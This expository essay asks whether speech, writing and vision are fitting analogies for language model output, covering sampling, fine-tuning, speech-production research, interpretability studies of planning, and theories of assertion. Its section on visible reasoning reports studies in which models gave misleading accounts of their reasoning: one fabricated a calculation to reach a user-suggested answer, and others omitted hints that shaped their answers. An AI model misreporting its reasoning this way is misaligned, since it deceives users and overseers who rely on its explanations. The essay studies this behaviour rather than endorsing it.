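# Speech, Writing and Vision as Analogies for Language Model Outputs

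## How language models produce text, and how an analogy is tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Companies build these networks into chatbots, writing aids and programs that carry out tasks on a computer. People usually say that these systems speak, write and, if they take in pictures, see. These verbs compare the systems to humans, and people reason from the comparison. Someone who hears that a machine speaks may conclude that it understands or wants something, while someone else may conclude that it can do no harm because it only produces words.

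The habit is older than the current systems. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. The linguist Emily Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversation with it. To judge what follows from such comparisons, a reader needs to know something about how a model produces text and how to distinguish good arguments by analogy from bad ones.

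### From a prompt to a reply

A language model generates text in a loop, one token at a time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a user who asks a chatbot who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and produces. In English, a token is usually a word or part of a word. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has twelve words and 27 tokens. The software then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token's meaning inside the network. The network's layers process the embeddings and produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token, perhaps "Charles", and appends it to the text. The network then processes the longer text and gives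 "Darwin" a high probability. The loop repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

No single step outputs a sentence. The probability of a whole text is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin derive the formula from the chain rule of probability, so it is exact. In one of their examples, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The formula doesn't specify how the network computes these probabilities, and much of the argument about language models is about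 that computation.

The network's raw output is a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the result favours the leading candidates. If uᵢ is the score of token i, then

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves at", and suppose for simplicity that the vocabulary has only three tokens.

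| Candidate | Score | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| noon | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| six | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| dawn | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The network and its scores are the same in both columns. At temperature 1, a hundred draws would give "dawn" about nine times; at 0.5, once or twice. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token is always chosen, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers avoid this with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Sampling from the unadjusted probabilities produces odd tokens fairly often, because there are so many of them, even though each is improbable. A person who gives two different answers to the same question may have had second thoughts, but a random draw is enough to explain why a chatbot does it.

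### What fine-tuning adds, and what surrounds the model

To train a base model, developers run text from the web and from books through a network, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust its weights (the network's internal numbers) to make that token more probable. They repeat this on a huge scale. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. In the ferry example, the penalty would be 0.41 if the next token were "noon" and 2.41 if it were "dawn".

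A model trained this way continues text instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early failure in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That output would be reasonable as the next line in a list of exercises.

Fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. They also reward it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The loop that produces text stays the same, but a base model's probabilities estimate how a given kind of text usually continues, whereas fine-tuning pushes them towards replies that raters preferred or a checker passed, whether or not such replies were common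 in the original text. The popular summary that a chatbot outputs "the statistically likely next word" therefore fits a base model well and an assistant rather badly, unless one adds that developers have deliberately changed those probabilities.

It also matters whether a claim is about the bare model or the chatbot built around it. The bare model is a mathematical function that takes in tokens and returns probabilities. It has no turns or name, and a conversation doesn't change its weights. The chatbot also includes the sampling program, markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a system prompt, which is a hidden opening text that sets the assistant's role. Many systems also have a search engine or a component that converts images into a form the network can process. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's assistant Claude is thousands of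 tokens long and contains the statement that "Claude cares about people's well-being". If Claude later describes itself as caring, one source of that description is this statement, which its makers supplied.

Anyone asking whether "it" knows or says something therefore has to specify whether "it" means the bare model or a larger system that contains the model. The bare model cannot look anything up, but a system with a search engine can, and it can revise an answer based on the results.

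### How an argument from analogy works

In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines an analogy as a similarity of relations, in which the same pattern holds within two sets of things, however different the things themselves are. People value analogies because they carry conclusions from a familiar case, the source, to a new one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of the argument, in which the source and target share certain known features, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets in 1785. Like the Earth, which has life, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

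John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for analyzing arguments from analogy in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse took up the subject in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source and the target, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody yet knows whether the target shares. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy. If human speech is the source and model output is the target, grammatical sentences belong to the positive analogy and lungs to the negative. Whether models understand is disputed, and treating understanding as neutral leaves that question open at the start.

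Counting similarities doesn't settle such disputes. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody infers from this that congruent line segments do too.

The swan analogy lacks relevance, for which Hesse proposed two conditions. The shared features must be causally connected to the inferred one, and the target must not be known to lack any essential property of the source. Both conditions are too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one. As for the second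 condition, which properties count as essential depends on what one is trying to infer.

Paul Bartha, in a book of 2010, built this last point into the test itself. His account has two requirements:

- *Prior association.* In the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature that the argument projects onto the target. It may be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof.
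- *Potential for generalisation.* There must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

Even an argument that passes often shows only that an idea deserves investigation. When Franklin wrote "Let the experiment be made," he was asking for no more than that.

### Likeness of product, process and role

Comparisons between people and machines often mix several kinds of similarity that bear on different conclusions. Two things are similar in product when their outputs look the same, in process when they produce those outputs in the same way, and in role when they do the same job among people. Evidence for one kind of similarity is not evidence for another unless something connects the two.

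Flight shows the difference between product, process and role, and the facts about it are no longer in dispute. A gull and an aeroplane are alike in product, since both stay in the air and travel somewhere. Their processes are partly alike, because the wings of both support weight by pushing air downwards, but the gull drives itself forward by flapping and the aeroplane uses an engine. They have little in common in role. An airliner carries passengers and freight, which makes it most similar to trains and ships.

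Suppose someone uses what they know about gulls to predict how aeroplanes behave. A gliding gull loses lift if it tilts its wings too steeply against the oncoming air. They can correctly infer that an aeroplane does too, because the loss of lift comes from the way air flows over a wing, and the aeroplane has a wing in the same air. They would be wrong to infer that an aeroplane must flap because a gull has to flap on a long crossing in still air. The connection holds in the source, since the gull would sink without thrust, but not in the target, where an engine provides the thrust. They would also be wrong to infer that an airliner will go looking for fuel because a gull goes looking for food. This inference already fails in the source, because having wings doesn't explain why a gull looks for food.

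Comparing aeroplanes with birds is sound for lift and useless for appetite, and an overall verdict on whether aeroplanes are "like birds" would not separate the two cases. Someone could also make the opposite mistake and insist that aeroplanes do not really fly because they do not flap. That may be a defensible way to use the word, but aeroplanes still carry passengers through the air to their destinations.

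### What people infer from "it speaks"

The oldest of these inferences is that a machine that can talk understands what it says. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and has to tell them apart. The prior association is strong here, because people who can keep up a relevant conversation on any subject generally understand it. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA cast doubt on the generalisation. It could answer "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase, so it produced humanlike replies without understanding them. But Weizenbaum had picked the role of a therapist because it demands almost no knowledge of the world. ELIZA therefore shows that a short fluent exchange is not enough to infer understanding, but it has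 much less bearing on a system that gives correct answers across many fields.

Bender explains why the impression that a language model understands is so hard to dismiss. Readers make sense of words by working out what the author meant, which involves imagining a mind behind the text, and they do this by reflex even when a machine produced it. If that is right, the impression would arise whether or not the system understood anything, so it is poor evidence either way. Bender bases the conclusion that language models do not understand on a separate claim about process, that they manipulate only linguistic form.

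Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) similarly argue in *Deanthropomorphising NLP* that when a model correctly names Manchester as the city with the oldest train station, it has merely absorbed the fact that certain words occur together. However, Jurafsky and Martin report studies which found that language models internally represent the grammatical structure of sentences and track which phrases refer to the same person. These findings do not show that models understand language, but they show that models learn more than which words occur together.

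Others infer that the machine has aims. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, who worked with Google's conversational model LaMDA, published transcripts of his exchanges with it, and public debate followed over whether it was sentient. In the title of one post, he asked what LaMDA wants. Shardlow and Przybyła record that Lemoine said his opinions rested on his religious beliefs, so it isn't quite fair that the episode has become the standard example of a man fooled by fluent text.

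Words alone are weak evidence of what a language model wants. A person who says "I want to help" usually does want to, and says it partly for that reason. A base model can produce the same sentence because people have written it many times, and with a different opening it will continue a villain's monologue just as smoothly. Fine-tuning rewards outputs that achieve a result, so an assistant might pursue some result steadily whatever it writes about its wishes. What a system does across many tasks, particularly when something gets in its way, is better evidence of its aims.

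The claim "It speaks, so it is dangerous" combines two arguments that should be assessed separately. The first is that a thing that talks has purposes, and these may conflict with ours. This argument is no stronger than the inference from talking to having purposes. The second is that text can cause harm even if whatever produced it has no mind. A forged letter from a bank deceives its reader by what is on the page, so a model can do the same harm just by producing a similar letter. Someone who thinks language models understand nothing has no reason to find that letter less worrying.

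A language model's output can do harm even if nobody believes it, because a program can carry it out as a command. Jurafsky and Martin describe agents, systems that act by calling other programs, and say the technical difference from an ordinary chatbot is that the tokens the model can generate now include actions. The loop that drew "noon" or "dawn" can also draw the first token of an order to a supplier. The comparison with speech can lead to the opposite conclusion, that a language model is only talk, because words between people seldom change anything until somebody hears them and acts.

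## Human speech production and text generation compared step by step

Whether a language model produces sentences much as a speaker does depends on the process each uses. Psychologists have measured the human process closely, and much of what they know comes from a simple task in which a person sees a picture, such as one of a sheep, and names it as fast as possible while the experimenter times the delay.

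### Before a word comes out

A speaker takes about 600 milliseconds to begin naming a pictured object. *A Theory of Lexical Access in Speech Production* (Levelt et al.) divides this process into stages. In conceptual preparation, the speaker chooses a concept that fits the intention and has a word for it. The same animal could be "the sheep", "the ewe" or "that pest". Lexical selection then retrieves a lemma, which is the word as a grammatical item, without its sound. Phonological encoding retrieves the sounds and divides them into syllables, phonetic encoding works out the mouth movements for each syllable, and articulation carries them out. The speaker also monitors the result and corrects it.

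In fluent conversation, people produce two or three words a second this way, according to *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999). *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports the average timings below, which come from picture-naming experiments.

| Stage | Average time | Nearest counterpart in a text-only model |
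| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual preparation | 175 ms | Internal states that represent a meaning apart from any one language |
| Lexical selection | 75 ms | Scoring the tokens and drawing one |
| Retrieving the word's sounds | 80 ms | None, though models learn something about sound from text |
| Dividing them into syllables | 125 ms | None |
| Phonetic encoding | 145 ms | None |
| Articulation | starts at about 600 ms | None |
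| Self-monitoring | throughout | Each token becomes input to the next step |

The three stages that prepare the sound take 350 of the 600 milliseconds, so a text-only model has no counterpart for more than half of the interval. These figures are approximate and vary with a word's length, frequency and familiarity. *The Time Course of Language Production as Revealed by Pattern Classification* describes strictly ordered stages as one of two competing views.

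Longer utterances need more preparation, but not in proportion to their length. People take 740 to 800 milliseconds to start naming two objects, and they start before the second noun is ready. They take about 1,500 milliseconds to start describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball.

### Choosing the word and checking it

The closest match is at lexical selection, where Levelt's theory and a language model use the same mathematical rule. In the theory, the chance that a speaker selects a lemma within a very short time interval is that lemma's share of the total activation:

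P(lemma i) = aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of lemma i. Replacing aᵢ with exp(uᵢ / τ) gives the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities.

But the speech theory uses the rule to predict how long it takes to select a word, while a language model uses it to set how often each word is output. Suppose "sheep" has an activation of 6, "goat" 3 and "cow" 1. "Sheep" then has a 0.6 chance of being selected in each interval, and if the activations hold steady, selecting it takes 1/0.6, or about 1.7, intervals on average. If the speaker has just heard the word "goat" and its activation rises to 6, the chance for "sheep" drops to 6/13 and the average wait grows to about 2.2 intervals. The theory therefore predicts a delay, and Levelt reports that reaction times match such predictions. With the same numbers, a language model would take no longer than before but would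 output "goat" more often.

Conceptual preparation has a partial counterpart in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network and traced how its units, called features, influenced one another. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers then checked their results by changing the features' activity in the original model. When a prompt asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, largely the same features represented smallness and oppositeness, while other features determined the language of the answer. Replacing the oppositeness features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model produce synonyms in all three languages.

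The concept seems to come before its word here, but it came from the user's question, whereas Levelt's speaker starts from an intention. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Speakers monitor the concept they want to express, the syllabified word before they voice it, and the sound they produce. Levelt (1983) studied a large collection of spontaneous self-corrections and explained them by proposing that speakers continuously parse their own inner or overt speech. A language model has something like the check on sound, because its earlier output is part of its input and later text can correct it. The basic generation loop has no separate step that inspects a token after it is sampled and before it is output, although developers can add a filter.

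### Taking turns

The 600 milliseconds it takes to prepare a word is longer than the typical gap between turns in conversation, which is about 200 milliseconds. The gap may be even shorter, as *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds. A listener who waited for silence before preparing a word could not answer that quickly.

Levinson and Torreira propose that people prepare their reply while the other person is still talking. The listener works out early what kind of act the speaker is performing (a question, an offer) and roughly what it is about, drafts a response, and holds it until the turn is about to end. A quiz experiment by Sara Bögels and colleagues supports this. They asked about James Bond with the clue "007" either early or at the very end of the question. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, reports that participants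 answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early. Recordings of their brain activity showed signs of preparation within half a second of the clue.

People don't always start planning their speech as soon as they can. In an eye-tracking study that Meyer ran with Matthias Sjerps, participants had to describe a set of objects after a partner had described another set. They usually looked at their own set only when the partner had nearly finished. Waiting makes sense because planning speech while listening is slower and more prone to error.

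A text chatbot avoids all of this because it receives a finished message. The chatbot's pauses also mean something different. Between people, a gap of more than 700 milliseconds tends to come before a refusal or another unwelcome answer. In one recorded phone call, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and supplies the answer himself: "Probably not." When a chatbot takes two seconds, the cause is probably a busy server or a long computation.

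Native speech models narrow the gap between text generation and human speech by taking in and producing sound directly, as tokens. Older voice assistants chained three programs, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to produce a reply in text and one to read it out. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, was an early native speech model. Its audio coder divides sound into 12.5 frames a second and represents each frame with eight tokens, and a decoder turns the model's output tokens back into sound. Moshi processes the user's voice and its own at the same time, so the user can interrupt it. Kyutai reported a practical delay of about 200 milliseconds.

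Matching the human response delay doesn't show that a speech model uses the same process. A person has to start preparing a reply before the other speaker finishes because preparing a word takes 600 milliseconds, while Moshi can compute its next frame in a fraction of that time. The delay alone also can't show whether such a model prepares the content of a reply while the user is talking. Coding sound as tokens doesn't supply the missing bodily stages either. A speaker usually has to breathe in before a long answer, but a speech model can reproduce the sound of that breath from recordings without breathing.

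### How far ahead models plan

Rhyme is a good test of whether a model that outputs one token at a time plans ahead or improvises, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the previous line. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that Claude wrote verse word by word without much forethought.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit", and the words before the ending changed to fit. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended with the injected word. They found such features in only about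 half of the poems they examined, so either the tool missed them in the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) later examined how general the effect is. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to output that word and to produce a lead-up that fits it. Being able to predict future output from the network's internal states isn't enough, because the output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable, even though the program doesn't plan.

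The simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. In the Qwen-3 family, only models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) handled such cases consistently. Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them where a model had failed sharply improved its performance. In rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom prepared the rest of the line for it.

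Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more generous conclusion in *What's the plan?*, calling implicit planning universal. They tested 23 open models, the smallest with one billion parameters, by altering the internal state at a single position near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. One line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

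The disagreement is partly about where information about the rhyme is located and whether the model uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break, and these worked well on large models. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme at a substantial rate, peaking at 63 per cent. In every other model they tested, replacing the state at the line break had almost no effect, but changing the state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. Those models were apparently still using the word they had to rhyme with, more like a poet who glances back at the previous line than one who already has the ending in mind.

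Even so, this explanation has to account for a result from Maar and colleagues, who removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the models fill in the ending again. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. The middle of the second line had therefore made the rhyme more likely, whether or not the network had stored a particular target.

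Outside verse, the evidence for long-range planning is weaker. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's classifiers did no better eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequency. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, studied 2,000 stories from four models and could predict the type of event at least four events ahead from the networks' internal states. But these predictions were better than predictions from the story text alone only for the next event. A signal about the future may just reflect what the text so far makes likely. *Before the Choice* (2026) also raises the possibility that the classifier has learned to reconstruct the answer.

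People also start talking before they have found every word, so none of this sharply distinguishes language models from them. The evidence shows that models sometimes take later words into account, but not that they plan a whole reply before they begin.

### Comparisons with brains and readers

Researchers can also test whether the processes are alike by comparing the numbers inside a network with recordings from people's brains. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded electrical activity in epilepsy patients' brains as they listened to a podcast and ran the same words through GPT-2, an early language model. They argued that the brain and the model share three computations: predicting the next word before it arrives, measuring how surprising it is once it arrives, and representing each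 word in context.

A 2025 follow-up, *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, compared the order of processing in GPT2-XL and the brain. It used the numbers computed by each of the model's 48 layers, one layer at a time, to predict the signal at each electrode at various delays. In Broca's area, a region involved in language, later layers corresponded to later brain activity.

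*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the strongest models account for close to 100 per cent of the variation in brain responses that any model could explain. It also cites Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth's caution that features that predict brain activity well may be a by-product of training on next-word prediction, so they don't establish that the brain works by prediction. Critics also dispute the layer-by-layer interpretation, as in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026).

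Most of these experiments also concern listening, so they provide little evidence about Levelt's stages. Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) studied speakers as well. In *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, they recorded five pairs of patients in face-to-face conversation and used a model's embeddings to track the content of words in both speaker and listener. The results suggest that embeddings capture something about the meanings people exchange, but they don't show that a speaker finds words by running anything like a language model.

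Reading times offer an easier way to test whether models process text as people do. People linger on words they don't expect, and researchers measure unexpectedness with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is also the penalty used in training. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that the larger versions in several model families predicted text better but human reading times worse. If models processed text as readers do, one would expect the larger versions to predict both better. Part of the reason they don't is that large models have been trained on so much text that they predict names and other rare words better than people do.

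Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) qualify this finding in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. Earlier work had taken next-word probabilities only from a model's final layer, but they also took them from the inner layers. With the right layer, large models matched human reading times as well as small ones or better. So a model's size doesn't by itself make it a worse match for readers, although its actual output can drift away from human expectations as it improves. Even a good match doesn't show that models and readers use the same mechanism, because, as *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading* notes, wholly different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

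### How much language it takes to learn

Children learn from far less language than models do. Citing the psychologist Michael Frank, *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* puts a child's input at between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of what a language model needs. Exact counts are uncertain because researchers extrapolate from short recordings of a few families. One group trained a small model, BabyBERTa, on five million words of speech to children, which they considered roughly a six-year-old's experience. Ladyman and Nefdt's *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* gives a figure of two trillion training tokens for Llama 2, a model from 2023. That is 400,000 times as many, which is above Frank's range. Alibaba later reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3.

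BabyBERTa trained on its five million words ten times. It did well on some grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and much worse on other constructions. On questions, it was generally less accurate than most two-year-olds. But a word count leaves out most of what a child learns from, including tone of voice, gesture, the surrounding scene and people who answer back. Fine-tuning also depends on explicit correction, which children use little.

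The media scholar Marietta Kesting calls comparisons between children's learning and model training "false but discursively powerful" in *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children* (2025). Kesting traces them to Turing, who likened a child's brain to a notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. "False" is fair if the comparisons are taken to mean that children learn as models do. But one can still defend the narrower claim that a system can acquire most of English grammar from examples without anyone building the grammar in. That claim concerns what is possible in principle, and leaves open how children learn from a tiny fraction of the data.

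### Visible reasoning and inner speech

Many current models write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer, which people readily describe as thinking aloud or as an inner voice. This passage is ordinary output from the same token loop as the answer, even when the software hides it from the user. It has more in common with doing long multiplication on paper than with inner speech. In Levelt's theory, inner speech is a word that already has its syllables but no sound yet, so it comes late in speech production.

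A language model can use its own output to work through a problem, much as a person can by talking it through. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and critics have argued that a system which takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit because each step becomes input to the next. The text is therefore part of the computation, though it may not describe that computation accurately.

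Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum at roughly 92 while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning that comes before an answer can also mislead. In another of their examples, the model had to evaluate an expression containing the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't compute, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at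 Anthropic (2025) measured how often models fail to mention hints that they use. When a hint inserted into a question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

Maar and colleagues infer from results like these that if a model writes a justification for an answer that a hint has already settled, the answer must have been influencing the text before the justification existed. They count this as a form of implicit planning.

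People's explanations of their own behaviour fail in a similar way. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right and said they chose it for its quality. Anyone who checks a model's reasoning by reading it therefore has the same problem as someone who takes a colleague's word for why they made a decision.

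Some experimental models do not use words at this stage. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) examines a type in which the network feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, for a set number of steps, before it produces any text. Training scores only the visible answer, so nothing directly pushes the intermediate states to match words. If this is thinking, it is closer to thought without inner speech. Researchers have to use probes and interventions to find out what the steps contain.

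### Good models with different mechanisms

*The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* concludes from these differences that studying a language model to learn about human language is like studying a hot air balloon to learn how animals fly.

The philosophers of science Ladyman and Nefdt think this is too much to require of a model. Scientists often use models that leave out the mechanism or get it wrong. The best Earth-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures, and Newton's theory predicted most of their motion without explaining how gravity acts across space. Such models capture what Ladyman and Nefdt call modal structure, the pattern of what can and can't happen in a system. Language models capture part of that pattern for language, because they predict which words people would plausibly use in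 situations that never came up in training.

Some linguists object that their science should study a mental grammar, which actual sentences reveal only indirectly. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that many other linguists don't define the subject that way. Because of the amount of text involved, they are more guarded about learning, calling language models decent models of it under idealised conditions. Their view also explains how a text-only model can be useful for studying which sentences English speakers produce, but not for studying the 350 milliseconds in which a speaker turns a chosen word into mouth movements.

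## Whether a language model can assert, promise or lie

Listeners usually care less about how a speaker produces a sentence than about what the speaker is doing with it. "I'll be there at six" can be a promise, a prediction or a threat, and the listener can expect something different in each case. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's output can be any of these. Most of the debate concerns assertion, the act of stating something as true.

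### What people do in saying something

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts that a speaker performs with one sentence. Suppose a passenger tells a driver that the road is icy. The locutionary act is saying something with that meaning. The illocutionary act is what the passenger does in saying it, here warning the driver. The perlocutionary act is what the passenger brings about by saying it, such as making the driver slow down. A warning that the driver ignores is still a warning, so the effect doesn't determine which illocutionary act took place. When philosophers ask whether models perform speech acts, they usually mean illocutionary acts.

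Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) explained what a speaker means by appeal to intentions. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets out the three that Grice required:

- The speaker intends the audience to form a certain belief or respond in a certain way.
- The speaker intends the audience to recognise that intention.
- The speaker intends this recognition to be part of the reason why the audience forms the belief.

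A receptionist may leave the diary open where a patient will see it, wanting the patient to learn the date, but the patient can believe the diary without recognising anyone's intention. On this account, someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic means nothing by it, even if everybody runs.

### One sentence from two sources

Suppose a patient asks when their dental appointment is and is told, "Your appointment is on Tuesday." The same reply could come from a receptionist, a chatbot on the clinic's website that checks the diary, or a general-purpose chatbot that has no access to the diary.

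| Source | Who answers for its truth | Who is to blame if it is wrong | What the patient can rely on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receptionist | The receptionist and the clinic | The receptionist if she misread the diary, otherwise whoever wrote the wrong date | That she looked, that she will correct a mistake, and that the clinic will put it right |
| Clinic's chatbot | The clinic | The clinic, and perhaps its software supplier | The system's accuracy, and that the clinic will put a mistake right |
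| General-purpose chatbot | Nobody obvious | Perhaps the developer, if it advertised the product for such questions | Nothing, because the day is a guess |

Löhr says in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the commitments speech creates are directed at specific people. The receptionist owes the truth to the patient she is speaking to, so a stranger who overheard her has no claim to an apology if what she said was false.

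The patient could also learn the date from something that asserts nothing, as people learn the time from a clock. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) uses the philosopher Edward Craig's terms to distinguish an informant, which tells people things, from an indicator, which people can read information from. The clinic's chatbot could be an excellent indicator without being an informant, so whether the patient should believe the reply is a separate question from whether the chatbot asserted it.

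### Function and sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert. The producer's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people who deal with the producer must be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement because their outputs are only supposed to be probable continuations. If a base model continues "Your appointment is on" with "Tuesday", it has worked properly even if the appointment is on Wednesday. Fine-tuning a model for correctness, or for agreement with its sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn conclude that these models still can't assert, because nobody can sanction them.

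*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) divides what Butlin and Viebahn mean by this into three conditions. People must track the producer's credibility, the producer must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the producer. A receptionist who keeps getting dates wrong meets all three, since patients start to double-check what she tells them, she notices, and her standing at work suffers. Users can also track a chatbot's reliability, and developers adjust models in response to people's ratings. But Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which a poor rating is bad for the model, because it has no interests.

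In a thought experiment meant to show why interests matter, a thermometer has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds to their reports, yet hardly anyone would call its readings assertions.

But Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer lacks many other things. It can't defend or explain a reading, switch from reporting to joking, or represent what the reading means. Any of these gaps could explain why it doesn't seem to assert anything, and that intuition weakens as we imagine a thermometer with these abilities. Also, the purpose of sanctions is to keep speakers reliable, and retraining can do that for a model without being bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement also oddly implies that if a future model turned out to have interests, its sentence about Tuesday could become an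 assertion with no change in its wording, accuracy or use.

### Between a thermometer and a speaker

Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case both for and against the view that chatbots can make assertions. In favour, they note that people use chatbots largely because the outputs are often informative. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending. Users who worry about invented facts in an answer don't worry about them in a short story, which suggests that they take only the answer as a statement of fact. When a user challenges a reply, a chatbot can usually give reasons for it or withdraw it.

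Critics argue that chatbots can't make assertions because they lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, the ability to reason about other minds, or the right relation to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that these are matters of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day only partly meets these conditions, but is already doing something like what an older sibling does. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and put chatbots in the same broad category, although they think toddlers are probably closer to full assertion.

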